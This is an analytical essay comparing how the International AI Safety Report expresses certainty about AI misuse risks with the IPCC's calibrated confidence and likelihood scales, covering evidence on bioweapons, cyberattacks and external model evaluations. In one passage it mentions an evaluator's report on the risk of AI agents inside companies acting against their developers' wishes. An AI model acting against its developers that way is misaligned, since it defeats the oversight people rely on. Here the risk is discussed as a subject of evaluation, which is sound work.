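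The companies announced a decision about where the burden of proof lies. Under this kind of rule, a company adds safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model is safe enough without them. This is sensible when the possible harm is very large and the safeguards are fairly cheap. But because the rule requires safeguards whenever a company can't confirm that a model is safe enough, adding them doesn't show how dangerous the model is.

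Weak tests make it harder to rule out a risk. Suppose a company will add safeguards unless it can exclude a doubling of novices' success rate. In a small trial of one model, novices who use it succeed 1.1 times as often as those who don't, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.5. In a large trial of another model, the ratio is 1.3, with an interval from 1.1 to 1.6. The company can rule out a doubling for the second model but not the first, even though only the second trial gives good evidence that the model helps. On this evidence, a reader who took "could not rule out" as a sign of danger would rank the two models the wrong way round.

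In the Active Site trial, participants with AI did slightly worse on the main measure than those without it. But so few people succeeded in either group that one could truthfully report that the trial "could not rule out" a doubling of a novice's chance of success.

The announcements are still some evidence that the models had become more capable, which the benchmarks also show. Each was the company's first of its kind, so all three companies had apparently judged their earlier models too weak to need these measures, but could no longer say the same of the new ones. However, a change in a company's rules could also lead to such an announcement, and OpenAI had revised its framework earlier in 2025.

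A developer's announcement that it "could not rule out" that a model helps novices is weaker evidence the more often companies would say the same about harmless models. If a developer would say it about 95% of the models that really do help novices and 60% of those that don't, a reader who had put the chance of real help at 20% should raise it to about 28%. If the developer would say it about every new model, the reader's estimate should not change.

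The 2026 edition is therefore less justified in listing these decisions as evidence of risk. Its executive summary puts them under the heading "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing", but the only real-world events involved are the decisions themselves. The companies based them largely on their own tests, several of which the edition also reports separately, including Anthropic's uplift trial. Treating the trial and the safeguards as separate pieces of evidence therefore counts the trial twice.

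The three companies' decisions may not be independent confirmation. Once one leading developer has announced that it can't exclude a biological risk, a rival with a similar model would look reckless if it declared its own model safe. The decisions do show how developers respond to uncertainty, so the edition's box headed "Developer risk assessments and mitigations" is the right place for the three policies.

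### What outsiders can now check

Outsiders have had some access to unreleased models for several years. OpenAI stated in a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and with private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. It gave assessors early versions of o3 as well as the models it was about to launch. OpenAI said it reports the assessors' findings in its own system cards "where possible and relevant", so it chooses which findings to include.

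OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that external assessments are meant to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. Government testers are well placed to do this for claims about capability, because they can run their own tests and may have classified knowledge of weapons that companies lack. The title of an April 2026 Transformer newsletter, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, suggests dissatisfaction with how this works in practice.

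METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had the widest access. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, covers one section of an Anthropic risk report. According to the review, METR's reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. Such statements are valuable because readers learn from them that someone independent has seen the redacted material.

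The conditions for publishing have varied. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post, which disclosed both conditions at the top. Two later arrangements give assessors more freedom. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

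| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | What the company can do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version without guardrails, and raw reasoning | Review it and withhold approval |
| METR staff at Anthropic, October 2026 | Roughly what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto it |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | Material within a scope agreed with each assessor | Redact confidential information and request a delay |

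A company's power to redact matters less than the power to veto, as long as assessors can tell readers when a redaction affects their conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

So far, these checks have covered other subjects more than misuse. METR's report on the four companies concerned the risk that AI agents inside them would act against their developers' wishes, and its review for Anthropic concerned the automation of AI research. A bank examiner can inspect individual customers' accounts, and the equivalent for misuse would be access to a company's internal list of suspicious users. An assessor could then draw 50 cases from that list at random and estimate how typical the published cases are, without revealing anything about a particular user. This would address selective publication far better than another test of the model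 would.

Legal duties to report could help too. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a California law introduced a similar duty in January 2026. Both apply mainly to cases where serious harm has occurred, so a company that catches a hacker early may have nothing to report. The reports go to the authorities, so researchers will see only what the authorities decide to publish. Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain how useful the rules will be, because the rules are so recent.

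## How the Report expresses certainty without a formal scale

In the interim edition of May 2024, Bengio warned that in many cases the report did "not put forward confident views", because scientists were still forming a consensus on the risks of advanced AI. The report described what they understood at the time and where they agreed or disagreed. Bengio repeated the warning almost word for word in the 2025 edition. In the introduction to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped it and promised instead to identify gaps in the evidence wherever high uncertainty remained.

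The warning explains why the Report makes few confident claims, but not why it has no scale for certainty, since a scale can also express low confidence. No edition gives a reason in its foreword or introduction. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025), the chair and lead writers' account of the October 2025 update, doesn't give one either. It raises the concern that people get used to new abilities so quickly that it is hard to "maintain calibrated views" of AI progress, but it doesn't explain how the Report calibrates its own wording.

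The first two editions set a standard for sources by listing six signs of a high-quality one, including a clear description of its methods, an honest account of its limitations and influence in the scientific community. Such a list can help writers decide what to cite, but readers can't use it to judge how far to trust a finding. Much of the evidence on misuse would also fall short of this standard, for example Anthropic's unexplained estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in an intrusion campaign. The introduction to the 2026 edition no longer includes the list.

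### Grading in ordinary words

Without a scale, the writers grade the evidence through their choice of words. These are the main phrases in the 2026 edition's sections on misuse:

| Phrase | What Bengio and colleagues apply it to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong evidence" | Use of AI by criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers | How much evidence counts as strong |
| "Documented but not yet widespread" | Use of AI to influence people | How common "widespread" would be |
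| "Limited" | Systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or effective | Whether researchers looked and found little, or hardly looked |
| "Mixed" | Uplift in experiments on biological weapons | How many studies point each way, and how good they are |
| "Remains uncertain" | Whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks | Which answer is more probable |
| "In experimental settings" | AI's ability to persuade people | How much of the effect survives elsewhere |
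| "Some experts argue" | The barriers that still hold back novices who want to make weapons | How many experts disagree |

More than 30 people wrote the edition, and nothing in it ensures that they all meant the same thing by "strong". The cyber section uses "strong evidence" both for attackers' use of AI, where its evidence is mainly threat intelligence, and for AI's help in finding software flaws, where its evidence is mostly tests. The section on criminal content cites studies as "strong evidence" of harm from fake content, although most of its evidence comes from incident databases. All three statements may be reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether the writers would have rated them equally.

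"Limited" is more ambiguous, because it can describe the amount of evidence, the size of a risk or the size of an effect. In the 2025 edition, Bengio described attackers' use of AI as "presenting growing but currently limited risks", meaning that the risks were fairly small. When Bengio and colleagues write that the evidence on real-world manipulation is limited, they mean that researchers know little about it. A reader who confuses the two meanings will mistake a lack of evidence for a low risk.

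The Report itself sometimes treats a lack of evidence that something is widespread as evidence that it isn't. A heading in the 2026 edition describes the use of AI to influence people as "documented but not yet widespread", and the executive summary repeats this claim. The text below the heading says only that there is "limited systematic evidence" of widespread or effective manipulation. If few researchers have looked, manipulation could be widespread without anyone having shown it.

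The 2025 edition handled the same problem better. It included a diagram of the stages between an intention to manipulate public opinion and an effect on society. According to the caption, the evidence is strong for AI's technical ability to create the content but becomes sparse at the later stages. Bengio added that this reflects "research gaps rather than a proven ineffectiveness" of such campaigns. A single adjective could not have graded each stage separately or explained how to interpret the lack of evidence. The 2026 edition's section on manipulation has no comparable diagram.

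The word "mixed" works well when the results follow it. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether AI persuades people better when it tailors its arguments to them, then explain that some studies found a gain of about 3 percentage points and others found a small effect or none. These details show that the disagreement is between a small effect and no effect. Without them, "mixed" could also have meant that some studies found a huge effect and others found that personalisation backfires.

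Phrases that name the setting, such as "in experimental settings", are probably the most dependable of these devices. They describe the evidence and leave the reader to judge how well it applies elsewhere. Verbs are harder to interpret. "AI systems can discover software vulnerabilities" is true even if a system has succeeded only once in 100 attempts. "Could" is weaker still, because it may refer to what current systems can do or to what future ones might do.

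The Report often presents disagreement by attributing views to unnamed experts. On biological weapons, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts think AI makes development "somewhat easier" than internet access alone does. Others argue that novices still face serious obstacles, including getting equipment and carrying out complex procedures. These views are compatible, because a task can become somewhat easier and still be very difficult. Experts cited in the 2025 edition did disagree about risks such as AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks. Some thought large-scale harm was decades away, while others thought it possible within a few years. Bengio and colleagues don't indicate how many experts held each view, so a reader can't tell whether the experts were evenly split or only a few dissented.

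Every section on a risk in the 2026 edition also has passages headed "Updates" and "Evidence gaps". The gaps are specific. For example, experts have reached little consensus on how common AI-enabled extortion is, and researchers don't know whether AI is as good at instilling false beliefs as true ones. But the writers rarely qualify a finding to reflect the gaps that affect it. In the section on biological and chemical weapons, they acknowledge that evaluators have paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones, but the first key point covers both kinds of weapon in one sentence, with the same degree of certainty.

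The 2026 edition includes forecasts of AI capabilities developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, and four OECD scenarios that range from stagnation to faster progress. The executive summary calls it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow down, continue at the current rate or accelerate dramatically, without ranking these possibilities. Because the forecasts and scenarios concern what AI will be able to do, they don't give a probability for any kind of misuse.

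The October 2025 update cites a more precise prediction by the UK's NCSC that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. The NCSC supplied both the phrase and the number. The update's own list of key points omits both and states only that national authorities "predict" more accessible and effective cybercrime, so a reader of that list can't tell whether the authorities thought this almost certain or more likely than not.

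### The verdicts on AI's part in cyber threats

The Report's closest equivalent to a graded matrix is a table in the 2026 edition's section on cyberattacks. For each of four types of threat, Bengio and colleagues describe the trend between 2024 and 2025, summarize the evidence about AI, and judge whether AI contributed to the trend.

| Threat | Trend | Evidence about AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
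| Phishing and deepfakes | Increase | Confirmed use in real operations | AI is "very likely" to have contributed |
| Influence operations | "Sustained high levels" | Confirmed use in real operations | AI is "likely" to have contributed |
| Theft of data and credentials | Increase | "Indications" that AI can meaningfully assist attackers | AI's contribution "appears to be limited" and is likely secondary to other factors |
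| Developing attacks and exploits | Increase | "Indications" that AI can meaningfully assist attackers | AI appears to have contributed but is likely secondary to other factors |

Neither the table nor the surrounding text defines "likely" or "very likely", whereas in an IPCC report "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. A reader could therefore take the verdict on phishing to mean 75% or 99% without misreading it.

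The verdicts also mix the probability that AI played a part ("very likely to have contributed") with the size of that part ("limited" and "secondary"). The four verdicts don't form a single ranking, because AI's contribution to data theft could be certain but very small.

The word "contributed" is ambiguous in the same way. In the row on phishing, Microsoft reports a 32% rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025. If attacks rose from 100 to 132, AI would have contributed whether it enabled 2 of the 32 extra attacks or 30. Bengio and colleagues write in the caption that they are assessing whether AI contributed "materially", but they don't explain how much would be material. Since many criminals use AI, it almost certainly enabled at least a few attacks, but it is much less clear that it caused most of the increase.

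Bengio and colleagues give two reasons for their verdict on phishing. The task is clearly within AI's capabilities, and several sources report that multiple actors use AI in real operations. Both reasons seem to apply to data theft as well. In that row, Anthropic describes a criminal who relied heavily on Claude to write malware, Google reports malicious code that called on AI while running, and another source describes ransomware operators with a destructive script that a language model had probably written. Yet the verdict on data theft is that AI's contribution was limited. Bengio and colleagues must have relied on some further, unstated judgement, perhaps about how common AI use is in each kind of attack or how much it helps.

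The trend has little effect on the verdict. Influence operations receive the second-strongest verdict without any recorded increase, and it isn't clear what contributing to "sustained high levels" would involve. Although the column is headed "Observed trend", the only evidence for this trend is a prediction by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence that such activities "will continue for the foreseeable future" and will almost certainly increase.

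A rising trend and confirmed use don't by themselves justify "very likely". Suppose a reader begins with no opinion, and so puts the chance that AI contributed materially at 50%. Criminals use chatbots for the same reasons as everyone else, so we would probably see confirmed use even if it made no difference to the number of attacks. Suppose the chance of seeing it is 100% if AI contributed and 90% if it didn't. Phishing might also have increased anyway, so suppose the chance of an increase is 80% with a contribution and 60% without one. If the two observations are independent, the reader's estimate should rise to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.54), or about 60%. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar with any others that made both observations fairly unsurprising.

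Microsoft was more cautious about its own data, writing in the statement that Bengio and colleagues quote in the phishing row that the escalation "may reflect adversaries' increasing use of AI". "Identity-based attacks" is also a broader category than phishing, since it can include password guessing, which doesn't require a convincing message.

The verdict on phishing is probably still right. Language models are very good at writing fluent messages cheaply and in large numbers, and they can tailor a message to its target. The same edition reproduces a phishing email that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from an AI-written profile of the recipient. This is a better argument than the one in the table because it concerns how much AI helps.

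According to the caption, phishing and other attacks that rely purely on deceiving people are outside the scope of the cyber section and appear only for comparison. The strongest verdict, "very likely", therefore concerns a threat that the section doesn't cover. For data theft and the development of attacks, which it does cover, the Report rates AI as secondary to other factors. This fits the section's main conclusion that AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks remains uncertain.

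### Two findings across the editions

Because the Report's words for certainty have no fixed meanings, a change of wording between editions may reflect new evidence or only a different way of phrasing the same finding. The findings on biological weapons and cyberattacks include examples of both kinds of change. The comparison below leaves out the November 2025 update, which covers risk management and technical mitigations, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

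| Edition | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | AI does "not present a clear current threat" | No "substantial evidence" that AI can automate sophisticated tasks |
| First full, January 2025 | AI is "lowering some barriers" for novices and experts | Attackers "are beginning to use" AI |
| First update, October 2025 | AI "could soon assist users"; the evidence is "limited and contested" | Performance in tests "is translating into real-world impacts" |
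| Second full, February 2026 | Evidence of uplift is "mixed"; the effect on overall risk is very uncertain | "Strong evidence" of use; the effect on scale and severity "remains uncertain" |

The interim edition's key point on biological weapons could mean that AI posed no real threat or that nobody could tell whether it did. The section itself supports only the second reading, because it says that few studies had measured uplift and that it remained unclear whether AI helped malicious actors more than the internet did.

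New evidence partly explains the stronger claim of January 2025. OpenAI had tested its model o1, and evaluators rated the model's plans above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. They also preferred its laboratory instructions to the experts' 80% of the time, compared with 55% for the earlier GPT-4. These results demonstrate a capability, but OpenAI hadn't assessed how useful the model would be to novices. The January 2025 edition cited a test in which language models helped novices make plans faster than they could with the internet alone. But it also reported that a range of models had brought no significant improvement over plans made with only the internet, and it called the models' practical usefulness for novices uncertain. The claim that AI was lowering barriers for novices therefore went somewhat further than the new evidence.

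By October 2025 the evidence had grown again. OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and three developers had added safeguards because they couldn't rule out a risk. But the main claim had become weaker. In January it was that AI was already lowering barriers, and in October that AI "could soon assist" people who wanted to develop biological weapons. A key point in the same update states that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", and in an article published the same day, Bengio and colleagues wrote that advanced models "could now assist in developing biological weapons". The same three people were responsible for both publications and had the same evidence for all three statements, so the differences between "are", "could now" and "could soon" can only be in the wording.

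The change from "limited and contested" to "mixed" in February 2026 was also mostly a change of wording. The positive result that made the evidence mixed came from Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, which the company had published well before the October update. The 2026 edition does report some newer work, including a study in which an AI model designed a significantly modified virus that infects only bacteria. But that study used a specialised model, so it doesn't measure how much a chatbot helps a novice.

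The text of the interim edition had already used "mixed" to describe two early studies. The 2026 edition used the same word, even though the evidence by then included a trial in which AI gave substantial assistance, so a reader who compared the two editions would conclude that the evidence hadn't changed.

Between the interim edition and January 2025, the finding on cyberattacks changed in strength, and its subject shifted from whether AI could automate sophisticated tasks to how AI had been observed in use. New evidence supported progress in both capability and use. OpenAI's o1 detected 79% of the vulnerabilities in one test based on DARPA's competition, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, released four months earlier. Google's Big Sleep had helped to discover a previously unknown flaw in the widely used database software SQLite. State-sponsored groups had reportedly used AI to analyse published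 vulnerabilities and fix errors in their code. Bengio described AI's abilities as reaching only low- and medium-complexity tasks.

The October update went further and claimed that performance in tests was translating into real-world impacts. It cited companies' reports that attackers were using their models and a report from Europol, the EU's police agency, of a rise in language models made for criminals. This was new evidence of use, but nobody had shown that higher test scores led to more damage. Four months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote almost the opposite, that performance in controlled settings gives "only limited insight" into real-world attack potential. The later statement was better supported at the time. It rested on evidence that test results did not carry over reliably to harder targets, whereas the October update inferred real-world effects from evidence that attackers used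 AI.

The Report's claims about the use of AI in cyberattacks grew stronger as the evidence did. The 2026 edition's "strong evidence" of use reflects new material, including the intrusion campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The claims about AI's effects, however, rose and fell with little new evidence in either direction. The 2026 edition is uncertain about scale and severity because AI's effect is difficult to separate from better detection and other causes, but this was just as difficult in October, when the update did not mention the problem.

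The 2025 edition also used footnotes to warn that some findings might soon be out of date. The key points of the cyber and biology sections each had a footnote directing readers to the chair's note on o3, in which Bengio wrote that no information yet existed to confirm or rule out major new risks from the model. The footnotes identified the findings most likely to change, but not how much they might change.

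### Qualifications that the executive summary drops

Many officials will read only the executive summary, so it matters which qualifications it keeps. The 2026 edition's summary preserves them best on criminal content, where it states that harm is well documented but that data on its prevalence and severity remain limited. The body of the report reaches the same conclusion.

The executive summary's paragraph on cyberattacks loses much more. It leaves out that the organisers had planted the flaws behind the 77% figure, and it omits the section's most important qualification, that AI's effect on the overall scale and severity of attacks is uncertain. It still says that attackers use AI, but it replaces that qualification with uncertainty about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more from AI, which is mostly a question about the future. A minister who read only the summary wouldn't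 learn that it was uncertain whether AI had made cyberattacks worse so far. The summary also omits that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack.

The executive summary states that, in experiments on persuasion, AI-generated content "can be as effective as human-written content". The section's key points compare AI with "non-expert human participants", and its text adds that AI has matched human experts in writing static text. Several studies found AI more persuasive than non-experts, so the summary understates the section's findings on that comparison. However, a reader of the summary might also assume that AI can match a professional in conversation as well as in writing, which is a stronger claim than the section makes.

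The paragraph on biological and chemical weapons leaves out every experiment with human participants, including the trial in which AI gave substantial assistance and the earlier trials that found little or no effect. It states that AI can provide expert-level laboratory instructions and that developers couldn't rule out that it would help novices. It also usefully cautions that the importance of material barriers is difficult to assess. Readers therefore learn about the capability and the companies' precautions, but not about the evidence connecting that capability to what people can do with it.

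A summary can also be more cautious than the section it condenses. In the 2025 edition, the key points on biology state without qualification that AI can produce instructions that "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD". In the executive summary, Bengio wrote that an AI system "sometimes performed better than human experts with access to the internet". Both refer to tests of plans for biological weapons, in which evaluators rated the AI's plan higher in 72% of cases, according to the body of the report. "Surpass" leaves out the other 28%, and "sometimes" understates the result. The percentage would have been shorter and more informative than either phrase.

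## How IPCC assessments grade confidence and likelihood

The IPCC has three working groups: Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II covers impacts and adaptation, and Working Group III covers mitigation, which mostly means cutting emissions. All three use calibrated language, which consists of terms for certainty that the IPCC defined in advance. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules.

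### From evidence to a graded finding

A team of authors first grades the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust. The grade depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, which can include measurements, theory, model results and expert judgement. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

The team then grades agreement as low, medium or high. *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties* (Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues, 2011) defines agreement as consensus across the scientific community, not within the team. Agreement also differs from consistency between studies. If ten studies reach the same answer because they relied on the same poor dataset, scientists who know this may still disagree about the conclusion.

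Next, the team combines the two grades into one of five levels of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula, so two teams could both find medium evidence and high agreement and choose different levels. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, the team should report those two grades without a confidence level. The team should use "low" and "very low" confidence only for subjects of major concern, and should explain why it is presenting such a finding.

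The team adds a likelihood term only if it can support a probability, for example with statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. These are the terms, including three that the 2010 note lists as optional extras:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | more than 50%, up to 100% |
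| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The likelihood ranges are nested, so anything that is very likely is also likely. Their boundaries are deliberately "fuzzy". Authors who can give a more precise range, such as 90–95%, should do so. "About as likely as not" means the evidence supports roughly even odds. Authors must not use it to say that they don't know.

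IPCC authors normally use a likelihood term only when they have high or very high confidence in a finding, and then they needn't state their confidence. If their confidence is lower, they must state it. "Very likely" in an IPCC report therefore means that the probability is at least 90% and, unless the report says otherwise, that the authors judge the underlying science to be sound. The International AI Safety Report also uses "very likely" but doesn't define it.

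How far a team goes depends on what it knows about the quantity in question:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
|---|---|
| The quantity is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Evidence and agreement only |
| Its direction but not its size | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise evidence and agreement |
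| A range | A likelihood or probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
| The probability of an event or outcome | A likelihood term |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or a set of percentiles |

For every grade, the team must write a traceable account, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence and agreement and explains the judgement. Each key finding in a chapter's summary refers to the section with this account, so readers can look up why the team chose "medium" over "high".

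Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and to stick too closely to earlier estimates. One remedy is for each author to write down a private assessment before the discussion starts. When one finding depends on another, authors should grade the cause and the effect separately. For example, they may have little idea whether an ice sheet will start to collapse but still be fairly sure that the sea would rise a great deal if it did.

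### A finding from the sixth assessment

The sixth assessment followed the same steps, shown in IPCC's *Box 1.1, Figure 1*. Its 2021 report on physical science, for example, rated it "virtually certain" that land will keep warming more than the sea.

Measurements show that land has warmed faster than the ocean so far, and climate models reproduce the pattern. This is partly because land has less water to evaporate, and evaporation takes up heat. Under the 2010 note, this counts as robust evidence with high agreement, which justifies high or very high confidence. The authors could also use models to estimate a probability, and they chose the strongest term on the likelihood scale.

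When the evidence is overwhelming, IPCC authors may go one step beyond "virtually certain" and state a finding as fact, with no grade. At the meeting where governments approved the summary, Germany asked why the authors had not done this for the finding that land will warm faster than the ocean. According to *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC, they answered that natural variability can be large in the near term or at low levels of warming, so for a while land might not warm faster than the ocean. They kept the grade to allow for this.

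Delegates at the same meeting approved a finding on human influence as a statement of fact, but Saudi Arabia first objected to the word "unequivocally". The delegates agreed to say that humans had unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, where the draft had referred to the climate system. Governments approve these summaries line by line, so the final wording is partly negotiated, although the authors can defend their grades and often do.

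### Outcomes that are improbable but severe

Risk depends on both probability and consequence, so an unlikely outcome can matter more than a likely one. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore encourage authors to report the extreme values at either end of a distribution (its tails), with numbers where possible and in words otherwise. They emphasize outcomes that would be very large, long-lasting, widespread or irreversible.

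The fourth assessment had handled one such outcome poorly. *Uncertainty* recounts that it left out rapid changes in the flow of the polar ice sheets and only noted the omission. A coastal planner who relied on the published range could have built defences too low.

The fifth assessment's finding on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a better model. *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) quotes the finding that sensitivity is likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence), extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence) and very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

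Someone who saw only the likely range would know there was up to a 34% chance of a value outside it, but not how bad that value could be. The full finding allows up to a 10% chance of more than 6°C, which would be catastrophic. It also gives lower confidence at the dangerous end of the range than at the harmless end, which means less was known about the dangerous end.

### How the scale developed

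In the first assessment, in 1990, only Working Group I used calibrated language. In 2000, the IPCC issued its first common guidance, by Moss and Schneider, for the third assessment, but Working Group III didn't adopt it.

All three working groups used calibrated language in the fourth assessment (2007), but in different ways. Working Groups I and II used numerical scales for both confidence and likelihood, sometimes inconsistently. Confidence levels then had odds attached, such as "about 8 out of 10". Working Group III graded only evidence and agreement because it thought the other scales did not suit the disciplines it covers.

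The fourth assessment also made a notorious error when it rated as "very likely" a prediction that the Himalayan glaciers would melt completely by 2035. The intended date was about three centuries later. Calibrated language did not prevent the error, and it gave the wrong date an official probability of at least 90%.

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, a body of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures. It recommended that all the working groups adopt Working Group III's approach and add further judgements of uncertainty where possible. The IPCC drew on this advice in its guidance note that November, which made evidence and agreement the starting point for every group, kept likelihood as an option and removed the numerical odds from the confidence scale. The IPCC used the note for the fifth assessment and left it unchanged for the sixth so that readers could compare the two.

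A fixed scale makes it easier to compare claims across assessments, which is one of its main benefits. In the second assessment, Working Group I wrote that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. The third reported "new and stronger evidence" that human activities had caused most of the recent warming. The claim had grown stronger, but readers couldn't tell how sure the group was in either report. In 2007 the group called it "very likely" that rising greenhouse gas concentrations had caused most of the warming, and readers could look up what that term meant.

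### How consistently authors use it

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed people who were writing reports for the sixth assessment cycle. They emailed an online questionnaire in 2018, and 346 people opened it, though many skipped questions. Of the physical scientists, 87% called themselves familiar or very familiar with the guidance note, and 81% said they followed it always or very frequently. The figures for social scientists were 64% and 53%. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so each accounts for about six percentage points.

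The survey also asked the authors to give a numerical range for "likely" and "very unlikely", each combined with high or medium confidence. Kause and colleagues then checked whether the answers fell within the official range for each term.

| Phrase | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
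| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

These results are poor for people who write the reports, but the scoring was strict. An author who answered "60–90%" for "likely" would have failed, even though the official boundary at 66% is fuzzy. The low scores for medium confidence are also partly understandable, because authors who doubted the science behind a "likely" finding moved their estimates towards 50%. That is a sensible reaction, though not what the note prescribes.

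When evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors are supposed to give no level of confidence. Only 12% of respondents chose that option, and the rest picked a level.

*Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) studied three special reports from 2018 and 2019, on warming of 1.5°C, land, and the ocean and ice. Uptake of calibrated terms has been a great success by one measure, the number per page in summaries for policymakers. The average was 4.3 in the fourth assessment and about 11 in the two 2019 reports.

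Levels of confidence, however, made up between 79% and 98.5% of the calibrated terms in the three summaries. Grades of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but made up no more than 1.5% of the terms in the summaries. A policymaker who reads "medium confidence" in a summary therefore can't tell whether there were few studies or many that conflicted. The reader should be able to find out from the chapter, if its traceable account is good.

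Janzwood also interviewed 14 people, most of whom had helped write the two later reports. Some simply converted evidence and agreement into a level of confidence. Two thought that the level of confidence added something, because authors were putting their own names behind the finding. Several blamed inconsistencies on lack of time. Some teams added the calibrated terms only after they had written most of the text, which undermines the procedure because the grade is supposed to come out of the assessment.

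Some of the inconsistency is arguably appropriate, because a chapter on sea ice can draw on decades of satellite measurements that aren't available for a chapter on land rights. Mastrandrea and colleagues point out that the note dropped an earlier idea that its ways of expressing certainty form a hierarchy, so authors who report only evidence and agreement aren't doing worse work. But differences in evidence don't explain why authors in the same field sometimes read the same term differently.

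### The overlap between confidence and likelihood

The most serious conceptual objection is that confidence and likelihood are hard to distinguish. Under the 2010 rules, confidence is not a probability, but many statisticians define probability as a degree of belief. On that view, "high confidence that X is true" is an imprecise way to give a probability for X.

Janzwood describes two ways authors use the likelihood and confidence scales. Some treat them as interchangeable, using likelihood when they have numbers and confidence when they don't. Most treat likelihood as the output of a particular analysis and confidence as their opinion of whether to trust the result.

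The choice can change what the reader is told. Suppose a model gives a 95% probability that a glacier will lose half its ice by 2100. The authors think there is an 80% chance that the model is sound, and they would put the probability of the loss at 50% if it isn't. Their overall probability is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86%. Authors who include doubt about the model in the likelihood would call the loss "likely", while those who report it separately might write "very likely (medium confidence)". Both phrases are honest, but the second lets the reader distinguish the model's result from the doubt about the model.

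One chapter on glaciers handled a similar problem in a third way. Its models were fairly simple, so it dropped the likelihood term and reported medium confidence. One author admitted to Janzwood that the team hadn't done this consistently and wasn't sure whether it should.

Several critics want to change the scales. Mach and colleagues, some of whom helped write the 2010 note, proposed replacing confidence with five descriptions of the state of scientific understanding, such as "emerging" and "divergent". Helgeson and colleagues would attach confidence to the width of a probability range, so that authors could have high confidence in a wide range and lower confidence in a narrow one. Janzwood preferred to clarify the instructions and keep the scales, partly because authors already know them.

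### Is the language too cautious?

Herrando-Pérez and colleagues counted 3,191 calibrated terms in Working Group I's report for the fifth assessment. The average level of confidence was medium, and the typical likelihood was "likely" or "unlikely". In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower. The strongest and weakest categories together did not exceed 8% in any part of the report.

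They call this tone "remarkably conservative", given scientists' certainty that humans are changing the climate. They attribute it partly to the guidance, which encourages IPCC authors to report every source of uncertainty, and partly to the complexity of the subject. They also suspect that IPCC authors are wary because opponents of climate policy seize on every mistake.

The count is useful, but it doesn't establish that the authors were too cautious. It weights every finding equally and leaves out statements of fact, which have no calibrated terms to count. For example, the summary states as a fact that the climate system has taken up energy since the Industrial Revolution. It then grades ten separate contributions to this change, six of them with low or medium confidence. The count includes those six uncertain details but leaves out the conclusion itself. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues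 sensibly propose a top category for facts, so that readers can see them on the same scale.

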